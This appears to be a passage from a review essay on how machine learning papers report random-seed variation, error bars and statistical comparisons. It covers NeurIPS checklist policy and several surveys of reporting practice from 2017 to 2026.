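In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that they can use the checklist, but that a "No" answer is typically not grounds for rejection. It asks them to reward authors for being open about limitations and to point out anything critical that is missing. If a paper omits the checklist, however, NeurIPS rejects it without review.

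The checklist printed in Ennadir and colleagues' paper warns authors that reviewers will view a "No" unfavorably when the question is whether the main claims match the results or whether readers can reproduce the experiments. The question on error bars has no such warning.

In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to judge whether theory or experiments support a paper's claims. A reviewer may therefore reasonably reject a claim of superiority based on a 0.3-point gain from one run, but only if they notice the problem. In 2019, only 34% of reviewers said that the checklist answers were useful for evaluating a submission.

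Papers with more "Yes" answers tended to be accepted more often that year, but Pineau and colleagues caution that other factors, such as a paper's topic, could explain this.

### How strict the rule should be

The main argument for a loose rule is the cost of compute, especially for large suites of games and for language models. A strict minimum number of seeds would exclude some useful experiments and favour the laboratories with the most hardware.

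NeurIPS also accepts very different kinds of work. Under its 2026 reviewing guidelines, reviewers shouldn't penalise theory papers for lacking experiments. The guidelines include a category for highly original ideas that are too broad for one paper to validate, although the claims still need strong support. A small exploratory experiment may be enough to show an idea is feasible, but not that it beats an established method.

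No single number of seeds would suit even ordinary comparisons, because results vary across seeds by very different amounts from task to task. A minimum of five seeds would be more than some tasks need and far too few for others.

Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, objects more broadly to the checklist's "weird obsession with statistics". Recht, a co-author of the random search study that used 100 seeds, concedes that the 2021 question about error bars was not a bad one. The post alludes to the statistician Leo Breiman, who distinguished a culture that builds statistical models of data from one that judges algorithms by their predictions. Recht complains that the first is trying to strangle the second, which has been more successful. Machine learning has made great progress without much formal statistics, which suggests that researchers can recognise large improvements without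 it. This is weaker evidence that they can recognise gains of a few tenths of a point.

Stricter rules could also make authors less candid. If a "No" led to rejection, authors could add an uninformative error bar and answer "Yes". Coakley and colleagues found no evidence that introducing checklists made documentation improve faster, so a stricter question might achieve little unless reviewers checked the answers.

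The case for tightening the rule is strongest where it would require no extra training, because the compute argument doesn't apply there. Santos and colleagues and Ennadir and colleagues had already done several runs. NeurIPS could ask all authors to state how many times they trained each method and, if more than once, to report the individual scores or their spread. Authors who claim that one method beats another could also calculate an interval for the difference from the same runs.

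Authors who can do only one training run could still publish the result, but they would have to say that it comes from a single run. They would also have to limit their claim to the model they trained, unless they had other evidence about how much the results vary.

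## Whether reporting has changed

Far more AI papers now release code and data than a decade ago, and in at least one field more of them report standard deviations. There is much less evidence on how often authors train their models several times. Researchers have counted repeated runs and error bars in published papers, but they studied different fields and used different definitions.

### Practice around 2017

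Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs in seven well-known reinforcement learning papers. The papers that introduced DDPG and TRPO used five runs, as did a benchmark study of several algorithms. Another paper used three, and the paper that introduced PPO used three to nine. The remaining two, by Mnih and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, averaged only their best runs in some results. Colas and colleagues later wrote that every paper in this review used five seeds or fewer, but the review lists up to nine runs for PPO.

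Henderson and colleagues also compared how six papers reported scores for common baseline methods, and they list standard errors for only one, the benchmark study. That study reported an average return of about 2,148 for DDPG on HalfCheetah, with a standard error of 702. With five runs, that implies a standard deviation of about 1,570, or almost three-quarters of the average. The six papers were prominent and not a random sample, so they show how influential work reported results but not what was typical.

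For supervised learning there is a systematic review. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS*, screened the abstracts of 679 papers from NeurIPS 2017 and kept those that proposed a new supervised or partly supervised method for tabular data. Two reviewers read each paper in full, and a third settled disagreements. They reached a verdict on 121 papers:

- 39 papers (32%) gave confidence intervals for their scores.
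- None of those 39 explained how the authors had calculated the intervals or cited a source for the method.
- Four of 120 papers (3%) made a formal comparison between methods, such as a significance test.
- Nine papers (7%) distinguished between how well the trained model would do on new data and how well the algorithm would do if someone trained it again.

The 7% figure is the most relevant to random seeds. If a paper neither explains how it calculated its interval nor distinguishes between one trained model and the algorithm, readers can't tell which of the two the interval applies to.

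The reviewers agreed fairly well on which papers had confidence intervals, with kappa scores from 0.61 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. For formal comparisons, two pairs of reviewers scored 0.67 and 0.79, but the third pair scored only 0.19. The third pair also agreed poorly on how to distinguish a model from an algorithm. Kappa is unreliable when almost every answer is "no", but the 3% and 7% figures are still less certain than the 32%.

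Király and colleagues suspected that practice had become worse, and compared their results with Demšar's earlier review of ICML papers from 1999 to 2003. In that review, between 19% and 48% of papers a year reported confidence intervals or something similar, and up to 53% made a formal comparison. But the last figure includes several simpler ways of comparing methods. If only t-tests are counted, the share was 4% to 16%, so the evidence for a decline is weak.

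### Repeated training in 2019 and 2020

Pham and colleagues randomly sampled 454 papers from recent conferences on AI, software engineering and computer systems to check whether authors had trained the same model more than once. Of these papers, 225 trained and evaluated deep learning models, and only 19.5% of the 225 used several identical training runs. The share was 18.7% at the AI conferences and 25% at the others, but the 25% is just seven of 28 papers, too few to show a real difference.

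The sample included only papers that the conferences had chosen for talks. These are usually few and highly rated, so the share among all accepted papers could have been higher or lower.

Thirty-three of the sampled papers each reported a gain of less than 2.9 percentage points using a network that Pham and colleagues had also tested. The team had found accuracy gaps of up to 2.9 points between runs with the same fixed seeds. Since 23 of the 33 papers did not report repeated runs, the team concluded that chance had probably affected their findings.

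This conclusion is too broad. The 2.9-point gap was between the best and worst of 16 runs of the most variable network. If its scores followed a bell curve, the standard deviation was about 0.8 points, and two single runs would differ by 2.5 points or more only about 3% of the time. The 23 papers had not ruled out chance, but some of the larger gains they reported were probably real.

Many authors may not have repeated their runs because they didn't expect the results to differ. In the team's February 2020 survey, 31.9% of respondents believed that identical training runs without fixed seeds always give the same result, and another 21.8% were unsure. Respondents with more deep learning experience were no more likely to know that results vary. However, only 5.4% of the people the team emailed replied, and they may not be typical.

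### Three or five runs in reinforcement learning

Agarwal and colleagues charted the number of runs in 19 landmark reinforcement learning papers, in order of publication. They found that five or fewer runs became common after DQN brought neural networks to Atari games, and they attribute this to benchmarks that need much more computation. But the chart includes huge projects such as AlphaGo, which aimed to show that a computer could play Go at the highest level. One successful system is enough to show that, so the number of runs in these projects is little evidence of how researchers usually compare two methods.

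The papers that Agarwal and colleagues cite for earlier results on Atari 100k are a better guide, because they compare methods on the same 26 games:

| Runs per game | Papers |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 |

Fifteen of these 18 papers used three or five runs, much like the papers in Henderson and colleagues' review. On this benchmark, at least, the earlier calls for more seeds had changed little by 2021. The list doesn't show whether authors had started reporting the spread across runs more often.

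### More standard deviations in graph learning

The best evidence of improvement comes from graph machine learning, which trains models on networks of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule or papers that cite each other. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. The share of papers reporting standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since.

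Unlike most of the other counts, this one applies a single rule to one field over many years. But the rule is lenient, since a paper qualifies if more than 30% of its extracted results have a standard deviation, even if most don't.

The 2017 figure of 36.4% may also come from very few papers, such as four out of 11 or eight out of 22. With four out of 11, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 65%. The size of the rise is therefore uncertain, although 80% is well above that range.

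Ritzert built the collection by following citations from well-known graph learning papers, so it may leave out less connected work. In a check on ten papers, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the software found only 63.9% of the results it should have. The missing results would distort the trend only if the software missed results with standard deviations at a different rate from results without them, and if that difference changed over the years.

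The number of runs was harder to extract than the standard deviations. Authors often put it in an appendix and worded it in many different ways, so Ritzert needed a more capable language model for this step. When the number was unavailable, Ritzert assumed four runs.

### Fixed seeds and bare averages in language processing

Bethard examined 85 articles from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language processing research, and classified how each used random seeds. He considered the use risky in 48 articles (56%). Half of these used a single fixed seed, and the other half varied only the seed to compare methods. Risky and safe uses were about equally common in most years, so there was no clear improvement.

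Many other researchers would classify these articles differently. Henderson and colleagues recommended training each method with several seeds and comparing the results, but Bethard calls this risky if only the seed varies. By the more common standard, only the 24 articles with a single fixed seed (28%) clearly fell short. One use Bethard considers safe, training with several seeds and selecting the best model, becomes best-of-N reporting if authors present the selected score as typical of their method.

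Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, write that many recent papers report only an average over several seeds, without the spread. This is an informed impression, since they don't count such papers.

Yuan and Zobel's own experiments show that an average score can conceal large variation between runs. They trained several language models, including BERT, 100 times each on up to three tasks: judging the sentiment of financial news, detecting false claims and answering yes-or-no questions. In nine of 11 combinations of model and task, the standard deviation of the F1 score was over 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a standard deviation of 0.075, the difference between two five-run averages of the same model would have a standard deviation of about 0.047. According to Yuan and Zobel, researchers have presented differences of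 less than 0.02 as improvements.

That spread is unusually large, perhaps partly because the researchers did not tune the models for each task. But a reader who sees only an average cannot tell whether a model is stable.

### Code and data in 56,800 papers

Coakley and colleagues did by far the largest count. They collected the 56,800 main-conference papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS for 2014 to 2024 and ran the text of each one through a Google language model. The model classified 52,328 of them as empirical and checked these for seven items: open code, open datasets, the split between training and test data, pseudocode (an informal outline of the algorithm), hardware, software versions, and the experimental set-up.

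| Empirical papers that | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| link to open code | 13% | 69% |
| use open datasets | 68% | 91% |
| do both | 11% | 64% |
| do neither | 29% | 4% |
| document at least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |
| document all seven | 0.1% | 1.7% |

To check the language model, the researchers classified 160 papers by hand. The model was right about open code in 93% of them and about open datasets in 94%. Errors of that size can't explain a rise from 11% to 64%. The model was less accurate on the experimental set-up, at 80%. It checked only whether a paper mentioned a link to its code, not whether the link worked or the code was complete.

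The seven items do not include the number of seeds or error bars. Neither does the earlier study's list of 20 characteristics, from which the researchers chose most of the seven. Open code makes it easier for someone else to train the model with more seeds, but that person has to pay for the extra runs, and the published table still shows only the original result.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They didn't rerun any experiments for this. They took two success rates from a 2025 replication study, in which a team reproduced six of seven papers with open code and data (86%) and five of 15 papers with open data only (33%). They then applied these rates to each year's papers:

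2014: 11% × 0.86 + 57% × 0.33 ≈ 28%

2024: 64% × 0.86 + 27% × 0.33 ≈ 64%

Papers without open data count as zero in this calculation, because the researchers had no success rate for them. Since the calculation uses the same two rates for every year, the estimate rises automatically as more authors share code and data. The rates are very uncertain because they come from only 22 papers. The 2024 estimate would be about 35% with both rates at the low end of their 95% confidence intervals and about 78% with both at the high end.

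Even a precise estimate would provide little information about seed variation. The replication study tested whether another team reached the same conclusions from the same data, which a team could do by running the original code with the original seed.

### The effect of checklists

Coakley and colleagues found no evidence that documentation improved faster after conferences introduced checklists. For each of the seven items at each of the five conferences, they fitted one trend line to the years before the checklist and another to the years after it. The later line was steeper in 15 of the 35 cases, and chance alone would produce about 17 or 18 (p = 0.84). At NeurIPS, for example, the share of papers with open code rose by 5.0 percentage points a year before the 2019 checklist and by 4.9 points a year after it.

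In some of those 35 cases, the conference had not asked for the item, so a checklist could hardly have improved its reporting directly. Excluding these cases makes no real difference, since the later line was steeper in 12 of the remaining 26.

The method could miss a real effect, though. The use of open datasets was already high, so it could not keep rising at the same speed. If a checklist caused the share to jump and then level off, the later trend line might be flatter even though the checklist had worked. For ICML, the later line covers only 2023 and 2024. The results therefore give no sign that checklists helped in general, but they don't rule it out.

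Hardware is the clearest exception. The share of papers describing it rose faster after the checklist or guideline at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS the yearly increase went from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. The checklist may well have caused much of that jump. But authors may not respond the same way to a question about error bars, because a useful error bar may require several more training runs, while naming a GPU takes one sentence.

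Language processing conferences introduced a checklist in 2020, and some evidence suggests that it affected the reporting of statistics. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 anonymous responses to the checklist. They found signs that authors reported summary statistics more often after its introduction, along with validation scores, hyperparameters and information about efficiency.

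This is more relevant to seeds than the seven items are, but it is weaker evidence about cause and effect. Documentation at the AI conferences was already improving before they introduced checklists, so a rise in reporting in language processing might have happened anyway. A summary statistic can also be just an average, with no measure of variation.

The responses are self-reported. Magnusson and colleagues found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, as was the case at NeurIPS in 2019. Whatever the cause, authors who notice this pattern may prefer to answer "yes".

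### The counts side by side

| Source | Field and years | Sample | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 2015–2017 | 7 well-known papers | Averages of only the best runs | 2 papers |
| Király and colleagues | Supervised learning, NeurIPS 2017 | 121 papers | Confidence intervals for scores | 32% |
| Király and colleagues | Supervised learning, NeurIPS 2017 | 120 papers | Formal comparison between methods | 3% |
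| Pham and colleagues | AI, software engineering and systems, 2019–2020 | 225 papers chosen for talks | More than one identical training run | 19.5% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Atari 100k, up to 2021 | 18 papers | More than five runs per game | 3 papers |
| Bethard | Language processing, up to 2022 | 85 articles | A single fixed seed | 28% |
| Magnusson and colleagues | Language processing, from 2020 | 10,405 checklist responses | Authors' claims to release code | 46% |
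| Ritzert | Graph learning, 2017 and since 2022 | 885 papers over all years | Standard deviations on more than 30% of results | 36.4%, then about 80% |
| Coakley and colleagues | Five AI conferences, 2014 and 2024 | 52,328 empirical papers over all years | Open code and open data | 11%, then 64% |

The percentages for error bars and repeated runs are based on different definitions, so they shouldn't be read as a single trend. The different definitions could account for most of the apparent fall in reporting from 32% in 2017 to 19.5% around 2019, and the jump to 80% by 2022.

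If a researcher trains a model once and calculates a confidence interval from the test examples, Király and colleagues would count the paper, but Pham and colleagues would not. If a researcher trains a model five times and reports only the average, the paper has the repeated runs that Pham and colleagues looked for, but no confidence interval or standard deviation.

The samples differ as well. Reporting in papers chosen for talks, papers linked by citations and articles about random seeds may differ from reporting in an average paper. The two figures for open code, 46% and 69%, also describe different groups. Magnusson and colleagues studied submissions, including rejected ones, while Coakley and colleagues studied published papers.

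Only the counts by Ritzert and by Coakley and colleagues can show a trend, because each applies a single definition over many years, but one covers a single field and the other doesn't cover seeds. None of the counts in the table shows how many runs reinforcement learning or language model papers used in 2025 or 2026. Individual papers from those years range from three runs per Atari game to 350 seeds per condition in small environments, but these examples are too few to show what is typical.

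A proper count would no longer be expensive. Coakley and colleagues estimated that the input for all 56,800 papers would cost about $222 with the language model they chose. Someone could use the same approach to record the number of training runs, what the error bars measure, and whether the authors tested the difference between methods. The software would have to process appendices, because the number of runs is often reported there, and people would have to check a sample of its output by hand.

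### Why a standard deviation is not a test

Papers usually claim that one method is better than another, but most of these counts look at how authors describe each method separately. Király and colleagues also counted formal comparisons between methods, and found them in only four papers, while 39 papers had confidence intervals. None of the later counts in the table includes formal comparisons, so the rise in reporting of standard deviations doesn't show whether formal comparisons have become more common.

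Suppose that a paper reports an accuracy of 81.0 ± 0.8 for a new method and 80.2 ± 0.9 for an old one, and that the ± figures are standard deviations. Whether the difference is significant depends on the number of runs:

| Runs per method | p-value from Welch's test |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 0.23 |
| 10 | about 0.05 |
| 20 | about 0.005 |

The printed scores are identical in all three cases. If the ± figures were standard errors instead, the difference would not be significant, regardless of the number of runs. Readers need to know both the number of runs and what the ± means to judge whether the figures support or undermine the claim.

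The source of the variation also matters. Some repetitions in the graph learning papers come from cross-validation, and others may come from new seeds on fixed data.

Even a correct test can compare a new method with a poor version of the old one. Ritzert found that 67.1% of the graph learning papers he analysed included at least one method for which an earlier paper had reported a significantly better score. This was true of 16.8% of individual results.

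Chance probably accounts for some of these gaps, because the analysis compares each result with the best earlier score for the same method. If 20 earlier papers had tested the same method equally well, up to about 40% of ordinary new results could look significantly worse than at least one earlier result. The analysis doesn't correct for this. It also treats any difference as significant when neither paper reports a standard deviation.

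But some of the gaps come from poor tuning. On Peptides-struct, a dataset of small protein fragments, the paper that introduced the benchmark reported a low score for the GCN, a simple and widely used graph network. Later researchers tuned a GCN better, and it now has the best score on Ritzert's leaderboard. The original low score had exaggerated the improvement from newer, more complex networks.
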